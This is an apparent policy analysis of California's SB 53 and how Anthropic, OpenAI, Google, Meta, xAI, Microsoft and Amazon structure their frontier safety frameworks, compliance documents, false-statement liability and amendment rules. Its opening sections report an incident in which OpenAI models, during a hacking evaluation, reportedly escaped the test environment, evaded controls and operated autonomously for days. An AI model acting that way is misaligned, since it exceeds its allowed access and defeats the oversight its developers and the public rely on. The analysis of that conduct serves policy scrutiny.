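The incident was not obviously a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 either. OpenAI has reported no deaths or injuries, which leaves the category for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. That category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI designed this test to provoke hacking, but not an escape from the test environment, so lawyers could disagree about whether the exclusion applies. They could also disagree about whether the models deceived OpenAI or only evaded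 its controls.

### The PF after the incident

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that several AI policy specialists said the models appeared to have crossed the PF's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the Critical label but saw room for argument. The threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have included the most serious kinds.

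OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The FGF's Tier 3 uses almost the same definition, so the factual question would be the same under both documents. Only the PF makes a halt in development depend on the answer.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the misalignment protections because it lacked long-range autonomy. The PF defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The models in the July incident had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI's narrower reading of the PF would no longer excuse it from providing the protections. OpenAI could still argue that running an evaluation is not "large-scale internal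 deployment".

OpenAI did slow its work. For two weeks, it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. On August 7, it determined that Astra, a separate model then in development, might have Critical cyber capability. It required the strictest security for work on Astra and paused many Astra tasks until they met the new standard, but it let others continue, so the halt was incomplete. OpenAI could reply that its Preparedness Framework requires a halt only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and that it had begun specifying them.

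In the April 2025 PF, OpenAI also said it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level, though it did not promise to. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the PF to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version of either framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

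States that cannot enforce SB 53 also responded to the incident. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve its records and asking it to stop similar hacking evaluations until it could show they were under control. California's Attorney General did not sign the letter. The signatories said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not mention SB 53. Their states could therefore pursue OpenAI over the incident without relying on either of its frameworks.

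### OpenAI's proposals for SB 53

In August, OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that would require new models to be monitored for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Such incidents include a model breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

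These proposals would address a weakness in the Act, which lets a company describe its internal practices loosely and leave some of its tests unmonitored. A statutory duty would apply regardless of what the company wrote in its framework.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the added costs could also protect OpenAI from competition. Larger companies can afford more staff and monitoring equipment, while newer ones may struggle. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom about the burden of regulation on early-stage companies.

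How much this would hurt competitors depends on who has to comply. A monitoring rule limited to the large developers that already need a framework would spare most start-ups. Kimura's objection would be much stronger if California extended the rule to smaller developers. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

OpenAI already requires monitoring for all evaluations that involve tools, and for one major kind of training, when a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it added this rule to the FGF, California's Attorney General could enforce it under SB 53, without a new law. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, but it is an article on the company's website, and SB 53 does not require OpenAI to comply with it.

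## How other developers meet the same duty

Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have each published one main document about severe risks from their models, while Anthropic and OpenAI each have two. Only xAI has stated that its document complies with SB 53. Readers have to infer the legal status of the others from their contents, because the Act requires large developers to publish a framework but not to label it as one.

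### What each company has published

Microsoft wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 to carry out the Seoul commitments. A year later, it revised the framework to follow SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. Microsoft names all three in the change log but does not expressly call the document its SB 53 framework. It added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks it tracks but has not yet set thresholds for either. It also matched the framework's scope to the new laws and now runs a first round of tests on every model they cover.

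Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, replaced its earlier Frontier AI Framework. Much of the text follows SB 53, although it does not mention the Act. One of Meta's two tests for a frontier model is the statutory figure of 10^26 training operations, including those used for later modifications. Meta also promises to review the framework at least once a year, publish a justification when it changes the text, explain its redactions where it safely can, and give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models "as appropriate". Each of these promises has a counterpart in SB 53.

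Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Its statement of scope does not mention SB 53, though a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement of the FCF as part of the wider discussion that informed the text. Google DeepMind's website lists four versions since May 2024, with 3.1 still the newest in July 2026, and no separate compliance document.

xAI changed its document twice in less than a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) had a policy called the *Risk Management Framework*. On December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* with a nearly identical opening, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, and a statement that the document complies with the Act. xAI (2026) then issued a new text under the same title, effective June 30, which cites the EU Code and does not mention California.

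Amazon's position is the hardest to establish. Its undated *Frontier Model Safety Framework* refers to the Seoul commitments but not to SB 53. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but it does not describe how Amazon manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, which is one of the Act's ten required matters. That would be a serious gap if this were Amazon's California framework. Amazon may not need one, however, as the document gives no training figures that would show whether any of its models reaches the Act's compute threshold.

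| | Document | Date | Does the company call it its SB 53 framework? | Separate voluntary policy in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Cannot be determined; the scope section does not mention SB 53 | None listed |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 7, 2026 | No; it does not name SB 53 | No; this text replaced the earlier policy |
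| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 30, 2025; new text June 30, 2026 | In December, xAI said that it complied with the Act; the June text does not mention California | None known; the December text appears to replace the August policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Not expressly, but it names the Act in the scope and change log | None known; this is the original voluntary policy, revised |
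| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Undated | No; it does not mention SB 53 | This is the voluntary policy; whether a compliance framework also exists cannot be determined |

Any of the five could have revised its document since the date shown.

### Alternatives to separation

A company can avoid writing a second document by editing its existing policy to cover everything the law requires. Microsoft and Meta seem to have done this, and Google probably has too. The main difficulty is that the Act covers a lower level of harm, which Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with in their compliance frameworks.

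Google covers two levels of harm in one framework. Its older thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model could cause "severe" harm without further protections. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" harm, which call for a lighter version of the same process. Of the two so far, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other concerns models that might understand their situation and act covertly enough to undermine human control.

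Google does not say that it added these levels because of the law, and the levels do not make clear how its thresholds relate to the statutory figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A GovAI researcher's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the two levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how they differ in practice.

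A company with only one public document cannot easily deny that the document is binding. Suppose California's Attorney General accused Meta of breaking a promise in its framework, and Meta replied that the text was a voluntary policy. If Meta were a large frontier developer under the Act and had published nothing else, it would be admitting that it had no frontier AI framework, which is itself a violation. A company with two documents can call one of them voluntary without this risk.

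A second option is to keep one policy and attach a legal annex. None of the five is known to have done this for SB 53, but xAI added a training data disclosure under another California law, AB 2013, at the end of its December framework.

The legal effect of an SB 53 annex would depend on how the company wrote it. If the annex listed the ten required matters and pointed to the parts of the policy that cover each, those parts would belong to the framework, and the company would have to comply with them. If the annex covered all ten matters itself, the company could designate only the annex as its framework. The rest of the policy would then remain voluntary, and the company would have the same division as Anthropic and OpenAI, but in a single file.

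The third option is to replace the voluntary policy with a compliance text, as xAI appears to have done. Replacing a policy can look much like editing it, since xAI reused much of its August wording. Meta's revision has elements of both. Meta renamed the document and rewrote the thresholds, but its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the result as an updated and "more rigorous" version of the original.

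### xAI's limit on dangerous answers

In its December 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical limits, though SB 53 does not require any. Under one, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

The other limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. This was lenient, since a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would meet it.

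These limits became enforceable on January 1, 2026, because xAI had put them in the document it used to comply with SB 53. If xAI had then released a model that answered 60 of the 1,000 restricted questions, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty.

The Attorney General would still have faced some obstacles. xAI chose the test questions and wrote only that it "may publish" the results, although its transparency reports had to summarise the assessments it ran under the framework. xAI also allowed for some releases whose expected benefits might outweigh the risks found by a particular test, and its lawyers could have argued that this exception covered a model that missed the limit. That argument would be weaker for an ordinary public release than for xAI's own example, a model with risky hacking abilities that it gives only to trusted parties for defensive use.

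xAI would not need anyone's permission to withdraw the 1-in-20 limit. Removing a numerical condition for release is almost certainly a material modification, so xAI would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It would presumably remain liable for any release that broke the limit while the limit was in force.

The June 2026 text contains neither number. In it, xAI promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. The promise applies more widely than the old limits but is much harder to test, because xAI decides what is acceptable.

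Other parts of the new text are stronger. xAI added harmful manipulation to its risks, and its security planning now has to consider state-sponsored attackers. In December, it claimed only enough protection to stop a motivated non-state attacker. It also wrote then that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional and that it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. By June, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it described specific testing, training, filters and monitoring in response.

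The June document has no change log and no justification for dropping the numbers. This does not prove a violation, because SB 53 does not require the justification to be in the framework, and xAI could have published one elsewhere. xAI may also have written the June text for Europe and kept the December text as its California framework, in which case the 1-in-20 limit still binds it. The shared title makes it more likely that the June text replaced the December text, but xAI does not say in the June text what happened to the earlier one.

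### What a single document gains and costs

When a company uses a single document, readers do not have to compare two sets of thresholds or work out which promises are enforceable. More of the company's promises are also likely to be binding. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. SB 53 does not require such a promise, and OpenAI left its equivalent out of the FGF. Microsoft's promise is in its only known framework, so California could enforce it if that document is Microsoft's SB 53 framework.

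Another advantage is that changes must be explained publicly. If Microsoft removed the pause, both its own rules and California's SB 53 would require it to publish the new text within 30 days, and SB 53 would also require it to justify the change.

The GovAI researcher "tentatively" welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write a separate compliance framework, and does not think Anthropic or OpenAI needed one. This is a personal view, not GovAI's official position. The researcher also considers Google's single document weak on accountability. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", without explaining when it would do so or what information they would receive, or saying who can block a deployment.

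When a developer uses a single document for both legal compliance and voluntary policy, every ambitious sentence in it creates legal exposure. None of the five companies gives this as a reason for its wording, but several allow themselves exceptions to their stronger commitments. For models that reach its misuse thresholds, Google recommends a higher level of security than before, with background checks for staff who have sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response. Google can still accept less if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models.

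Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes company frameworks as having "weak teeth" and finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. That criticism covers Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google, Meta and xAI, so vague wording is not limited to companies with one document. xAI dropped its numbers, which fits the idea that legal exposure makes companies more cautious but does not prove it, because the new text gives no reason for the change.

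Meta's 2026 revision loosened its framework in one respect and tightened it in another. In the 2025 version, the response to a model at the critical risk threshold was "Stop". Meta changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", and the change log describes the new rule without really explaining why Meta replaced the old one. The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta still says it will continue developing such a model only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it generally only has to contribute substantially to one.

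Meta also added precise rules after SB 53 took effect. If a model scores at least 75 percent in any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and does not go ahead with the planned deployment until it has tested the model on harder challenges. An investigator could check this by comparing the test records with the release date. Meta commits less firmly on biology. It requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of the questions on one test of dangerous requests, but calls the figure "an illustrative example" and says it may change the tests.

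## What legal weight the voluntary policy keeps

Anthropic and OpenAI have each named a separate document as the one that satisfies SB 53, so the promises in the RSP and the PF have almost no legal force. The companies' statements about keeping those promises do have legal weight, because SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. No court is known to have interpreted these rules, so any account of how a judge would apply them to a voluntary policy is an inference from the text.

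### Whether content or label decides

SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and does not require developers to register it or give it a particular name. The RSP and the PF both contain such protocols. The Act's findings, in AGORA's copy, also support treating them as frameworks. Legislators wrote there that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of "frontier AI frameworks". In September 2025 they can only have meant documents such as the RSP and the PF, so they applied the statutory term to voluntary policies.

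A protocol for preventing a chemical attack that kills 5,000 people manages a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whatever the company calls it, because such an attack also kills more than 50. This weakens a defence the companies could raise, that their policies concern a different kind of risk because both set the bar for harm far above the statute's.

The wording of the duty gives the companies a better defence. A developer must publish "a" framework that covers all ten required matters, and the penalty is for failing to comply with "its own" framework. Both phrases suggest one framework per developer. The RSP would not qualify as that framework because it has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. A judge would have little reason to choose an incomplete policy over a fuller document that the company identifies as its framework. Treating both as binding would also increase a company's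 legal exposure whenever it published more than the law required.

The label matters less if the named framework is missing or has a serious gap. OpenAI was arguably in that position during the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, before it published the FGF. If a company's compliance framework did not mention outside testing but its voluntary policy did, the Attorney General could argue either that the company had failed to publish a compliant framework or that the voluntary policy filled the gap and was therefore binding. The Attorney General would probably rely on the failure to publish, because it would be easier to prove. The argument from content looks weak against Anthropic and OpenAI today.

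### The ban on false statements

The Act contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements, both in the section reproduced by Public.Law. One bars every frontier developer from making such statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. The other applies only to large developers and covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frontier AI framework.

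Suppose Anthropic falsely said it had followed the RSP when testing a new model for biological risks. The ban on false statements about the framework would probably not apply, because Anthropic's framework is the FCF. The more general ban would apply, because following the RSP is one of the ways Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. That ban is not limited to any document or medium, so it could cover a statement in a system card, a blog post or an interview.

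Voluntary policies lead companies to make many statements of this kind. Anthropic says it will "openly grade" its progress towards the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Missing a goal has no consequence under SB 53, but falsely reporting that a safety goal was met could be a violation. OpenAI also made such a statement when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. If OpenAI had instead told the public that Astra was below the threshold, despite having clear evidence to the contrary, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty.

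A promise can be misleading if the company already intends to break it when it publishes the policy. It is less clear what happens if a company means to keep a promise, abandons it a year later and leaves the policy on its website. The Act bans "making" a false statement, and a court would have to decide whether a company is still making one while it presents an outdated policy as current.

The ban probably does not cover a false claim about tests for harmful manipulation, because manipulation is not on the Act's list of risks. The Act does not define "materially", so a court would have to decide how much an error matters. The general ban covers frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, but SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

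The most important limit is the exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions. An honest executive who repeated a claim without an obvious check could fail the reasonableness test. An executive who knew the claim was false would not meet the good-faith condition, even if the claim sounded plausible.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, lists this exception among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Another of those changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. The two changes reinforce each other, because an auditor would have been well placed to discover that a company's account of its safety work was false.

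In an online discussion of the exception below the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant guessed that a company's bad faith would be hard to prove in court. That is probably true, but the Attorney General could also win by showing that a statement was unreasonable, which might require only the company's test records.

Another participant worried that the ban would encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement that might turn out to be wrong. Others replied that the law requires companies to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot avoid the subject. The participant answered that the incentive remains for interviews and blog posts, where companies can choose whether to discuss it.

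That concern applies to voluntary policies too, because much of what Anthropic publishes in its Risk Reports goes beyond what SB 53 requires. The risk of a penalty has not stopped Anthropic from publishing these reports, which it introduced after the ban took effect, but may have affected what the company chose to include.

When it published the FCF, Anthropic proposed that federal law should make it illegal for a developer "to lie about compliance with its framework". This is narrower than California's general ban on false claims. If Congress used only those words and the FCF was the framework, a lie about the RSP might be legal under the federal rule, a problem that California's ban avoids.

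### References from one document to the other

A company can make one document part of another by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. How much of the other text becomes binding depends largely on how clearly the company adopts it.

In the FGF, OpenAI writes that the PF and the FGF "together describe OpenAI's practices". This is a weak basis for incorporating the PF, because saying that a document describes your practices is different from promising to follow it. OpenAI also reserves the PF for its own approach, which suggests that it wanted to keep the two documents separate. It calls the PF the "foundation" of that approach only in its announcement of the FGF. The announcement is not part of the FGF and could only help a court interpret it.

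The FGF also refers readers to Appendix B of the PF for "additional detail about our deployment governance." This reference matters more because SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance and the review of risks before deployment. If the FGF's own account were not detailed enough to meet those requirements, OpenAI would need the appendix to comply and could hardly deny that the appendix was part of its framework.

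OpenAI could reply that the FGF is sufficient without the appendix. The FGF names the OpenAI companies responsible for compliance, mentions continuing legal reviews, and requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks. The words "additional detail" also suggest the appendix is supplementary. A court could reasonably decide either way.

Even if the Attorney General won this argument, the ruling would bind OpenAI only to its rules on who makes deployment decisions. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in section 2.2 of the PF, and the FGF does not mention that section.

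OpenAI uses firmer language about its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It says in the FGF that staff handle potential incidents as appropriate "according to the procedures described in" that plan. If OpenAI had written that it deploys models according to the procedures in Appendix B, those procedures would very probably be binding.

The phrase "together describe" may matter more under the ban on false statements, because it is a factual claim in OpenAI's legal framework that the PF helps describe what the company does. If OpenAI stopped following an important part of the PF and left that claim in place, the Attorney General could argue that the claim was misleading, without having to show that the PF was part of the framework. The FGF does not specify a version of the PF, so the claim would presumably apply to the rewritten PF once OpenAI adopts it.

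Anthropic's RSP, by contrast, states that separate compliance documents address statutory requirements. That reference does not make the RSP binding.

### Other laws and agreements

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. Consumer-protection laws generally ban deceptive claims to customers, and securities laws ban materially misleading statements to investors, so both could apply to false claims about a voluntary policy. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings. The defendants in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) include OpenAI OpCo, the company responsible for complying with SB 53.

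OpenAI has further obligations that other developers do not. When it restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, reviews how well OpenAI has kept them. The corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require additional protections or halt a release, and its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

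These agreements do not make the PF a legal obligation. However, if OpenAI ignored a safeguard in the PF to release a product sooner, that could be evidence that its directors had put commercial interests ahead of the mission. The advocates consider OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this duty, citing the Hugging Face incident among others. They have little direct evidence of what the directors considered, so the charge is still a suspicion.

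### A broken promise and a false statement

Suppose a large developer promises in its voluntary policy that outside biologists will test every new model before release, but says in its compliance framework only that it may consult outside experts. It then releases a frontier model that no outsider has tested.

Breaking the promise would probably not violate SB 53, because the company's framework allowed it to skip the tests. An employee whose job involved these risks might still have legal protection for reporting the decision to the Attorney General. The Act protects such employees when they report violations, and also when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The untested model might pose such a danger.

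The company could not legally stay silent about the missing tests, because its transparency report would have to cover the role of outside evaluators. The table shows how the result would depend on what the company said.

| What the company says after the release | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "No outside experts tested this model, although our policy called for it" | No violation, because the statement is true |
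| "Outside biologists tested this model", when managers know that none did | Violation |
| The same claim, because a manager honestly mistook a planned test for a completed one | Depends on whether it was reasonable not to check |
| "We follow our safety policy for every model" | Probably misleading, though the company could dispute whether the omission was material |
| "Our policy did not require outside tests for this model", based on a disputed reading | No violation if the company held that reading honestly and reasonably |

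The disputed reading resembles OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. If the PF was OpenAI's framework at the time and the company's public assurance that it complied with SB 53 was false, that assurance could itself have been a violation. OpenAI relied on wording it called ambiguous, which would then have affected both whether it had broken the policy and whether its denial was reasonable.

In October 2024, Anthropic publicly admitted that it had broken its voluntary policy, the RSP, by completing a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval had ended. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval to six months.

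If SB 53 had been in force at the time and the RSP had been purely voluntary, Anthropic could have accurately admitted finishing three days late without penalty. If the three-month interval had been in its legal framework, the delay would have been a violation, though presumably with a small penalty, and disclosing it would have given the Attorney General the evidence. A company is therefore freer to be candid about breaking a promise when that promise is not legally enforceable.

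### The argument for separation

Anthropic and OpenAI defend having separate documents mainly by saying that one covers legal duties and the other expresses the company's own approach. OpenAI adds that the PF is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so its definitions may differ from the law's. This is reasonable, because a definition that makes clear which companies and incidents a statute covers may be a poor guide to which future dangers a company should study.

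Separation may also let companies set more ambitious goals, because missing one carries no penalty under SB 53. This is an inference from the law and Anthropic's description of its Roadmap; Anthropic has not given it as a reason for having two documents. Anthropic says it wants goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable" to push staff to do difficult work. If each missed goal could cost up to $1 million, the company's lawyers would probably recommend easier ones.

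GovAI's assessment of RSP 3.0 gives some support to the argument for keeping uncertain plans out of a binding document. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, though it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI was discussing the move from firm promises to goals, but the same reasoning applies to uncertain plans.

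A company could arguably include its ambitions in the same document as its binding commitments if it labelled them clearly. A developer that wrote "we aim to finish this security project by March" would not obviously break its framework by finishing in May. Using two documents gives the company more certainty, because it would not have to argue in court about whether it had tried hard enough.

### The argument against separation

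The objection to separation is that a company can leave its most demanding promises out of the text the state can enforce. Not For Private Gain calls the FGF a "watered-down version" of the PF and says the difference casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the practices the FGF omits. It lists four: halting development at the Critical threshold, working with outside testers, covering models used internally, and making the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

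The list is mostly fair. The FGF does cover some internal models and mentions the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but it does not give the group the same responsibility. The advocates are less accurate in calling the FGF "narrower", because it covers harmful manipulation and a lower level of harm than the PF. Their criticism is strongest on what OpenAI must do after it finds a danger.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan in February that SB 53 set a low floor. He said the law requires a company to adopt a voluntary safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and not violate it. Separating the legal framework from the voluntary policy lowers that floor further, because a company can choose a less demanding plan to comply with the law and publish its preferred one elsewhere.

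The content of the enforceable document matters so much because SB 53 sets few standards of its own. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that the vetoed SB 1047 would have barred companies from deploying models that failed defined safety tests. SB 53 has no such rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that even a company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a deployed system has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Both points imply that a promise omitted from the framework usually has no statutory rule to replace it, though neither is about separation.

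Defenders of separation could reply that legislators chose this approach. The Assembly committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" and prescribing no particular standards for what companies disclose. OpenAI says it designed the FGF to meet "baseline legal requirements", which is consistent with that choice. Defenders could also argue that if companies had to use one document, they might delete their demanding promises. The public would then lose even the unenforceable version and could no longer notice when a company departs from it. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what Anthropic and OpenAI would have written in a single document.

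Anthropic and OpenAI both say that some demanding rules should come from outside the company. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid penalising the one that promised most. Anthropic writes in the RSP that third parties should probably decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

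OpenAI could make its own pause enforceable without waiting for Congress by copying the PF's rule on Critical models into the FGF. It would then risk a penalty that competitors without such a promise do not face. Microsoft may already face that risk because of its own promise to pause.

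## How each document can be changed

If OpenAI copied the PF's rule on Critical models into the FGF, it could later remove it. SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework but allows the company to rewrite it.

### What SB 53 requires

The section reproduced by Public.Law requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A company that reviews its framework and decides not to change it has complied. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

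The Act does not require outside approval for changes or forbid a developer from weakening its promises. A developer could lawfully replace "we will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards" with "we may consider further safeguards", as long as the new text still covered the ten required matters and the developer published its reasons in time. The Act sets no standard for those reasons. "Our competitors do not do this" would be a justification, but it would have to be true because the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would apply to it.

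The company may redact what it publishes, apparently including the justification, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

The Act does not define "material." A court would probably ask whether a change could affect how the company handles a catastrophic risk. Under that test, deleting a condition for release would be material and correcting a spelling mistake would not, but many changes fall between the two. "Modification" includes improvements, so a company has to justify adding a major safeguard as well as removing one. The Act does not address a series of small edits that together remove a safeguard, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the company should have treated them as one change.

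The 30-day period for publishing changes also leaves unclear whether an amendment takes effect before it is published. Suppose a developer deletes a release condition on June 1, on June 2 releases a model that the condition would have blocked, and publishes the new framework on July 1. It has met the deadline, but it may have broken its framework on June 2. The developer would say that the framework had changed the day before. The Attorney General could answer that a developer must comply with its published framework, so an unpublished amendment is no excuse. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a developer could escape any promise by privately amending its framework the night before a release.

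A developer avoids this problem if it publishes a weaker version of its framework before releasing a model. If the PF was OpenAI's framework in February 2026, OpenAI could have removed the legal objection to GPT-5.3-Codex this way.

### The companies' own rules

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company updates it. OpenAI does this in the last part of the FGF. Anthropic and OpenAI also set rules for changing their voluntary policies, though SB 53 does not require them to.

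| | SB 53's minimum | FGF | RSP 3.4 | PF, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals |
| Who approves them | Not specified | Not stated; two board bodies receive material updates "for oversight" | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision |
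| Regular review of the text | At least yearly | At least every 12 months | No fixed interval | At least yearly |
| When the public sees a change | Within 30 days, if material | Within 30 days, if material | On or before the day it takes effect | No deadline |
| Who can enforce the procedure | California's Attorney General | California's Attorney General | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Five officers may propose changes to the FGF: the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the FGF needs to stay adequate and state of the art. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. It then records the changes and its justifications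 for them in a public changelog.

OpenAI calls this an "update and approval process" but does not name anyone who gives approval. It does not promise that the two bodies will see a change before it takes effect or be able to reject it. The nonprofit committee's power to halt a release does not include a veto over changes to the wording.

OpenAI's procedure still has more force than it would in a voluntary policy. If OpenAI published a material change on time but never presented it to the committee, it would violate its own framework. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty, even though SB 53 itself does not require that step.

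Anthropic promises to publish every new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 is less strict, because it covers only material changes and gives a company another 30 days. Anthropic also promises to record the differences in a changelog. It does not promise to justify them, although it usually gives some explanation.

Anthropic's board could waive these rules by amending them or by overlooking a breach. The Trust has no veto over changes to the RSP, though its power to elect directors gives it some influence. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which may settle a disputed point without an amendment. The roughly annual outside review of procedure could find failures such as a skipped consultation or a late publication.

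Under the PF, OpenAI's chief executive can change a rule that would restrict the chief executive's own decisions, unless the board intervenes. OpenAI has revised its policy less often than Anthropic has. It has replaced the PF's text once, in April 2025, and by early November 2026 had not published the revision it announced that August. But the policy can change even when its text doesn't. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI left the PF's wording alone and explained in a system card what it had meant.

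### Five versions of the RSP

Anthropic revised the RSP four times in its first two years and five months, including the rewrite that produced version 3.0, and then four more times in the 134 days between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The table lists each change and how SB 53 would have applied to it if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Material under SB 53? |
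|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrites the policy, drops the unilateral commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards, and introduces Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Yes |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefines the automated research threshold, changes how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and states that Anthropic may still pause | Probably, because of the threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and requires regular briefings for the Trust | Arguable |
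| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and adjusts when Anthropic must analyse a single model | Probably, because of the threshold |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Redefines the automated research threshold again, and changes who sees Risk Reports and what they cover | Probably, because of the threshold |

Version 3.4 was still current on November 12, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, examined its wording. No later version is known.

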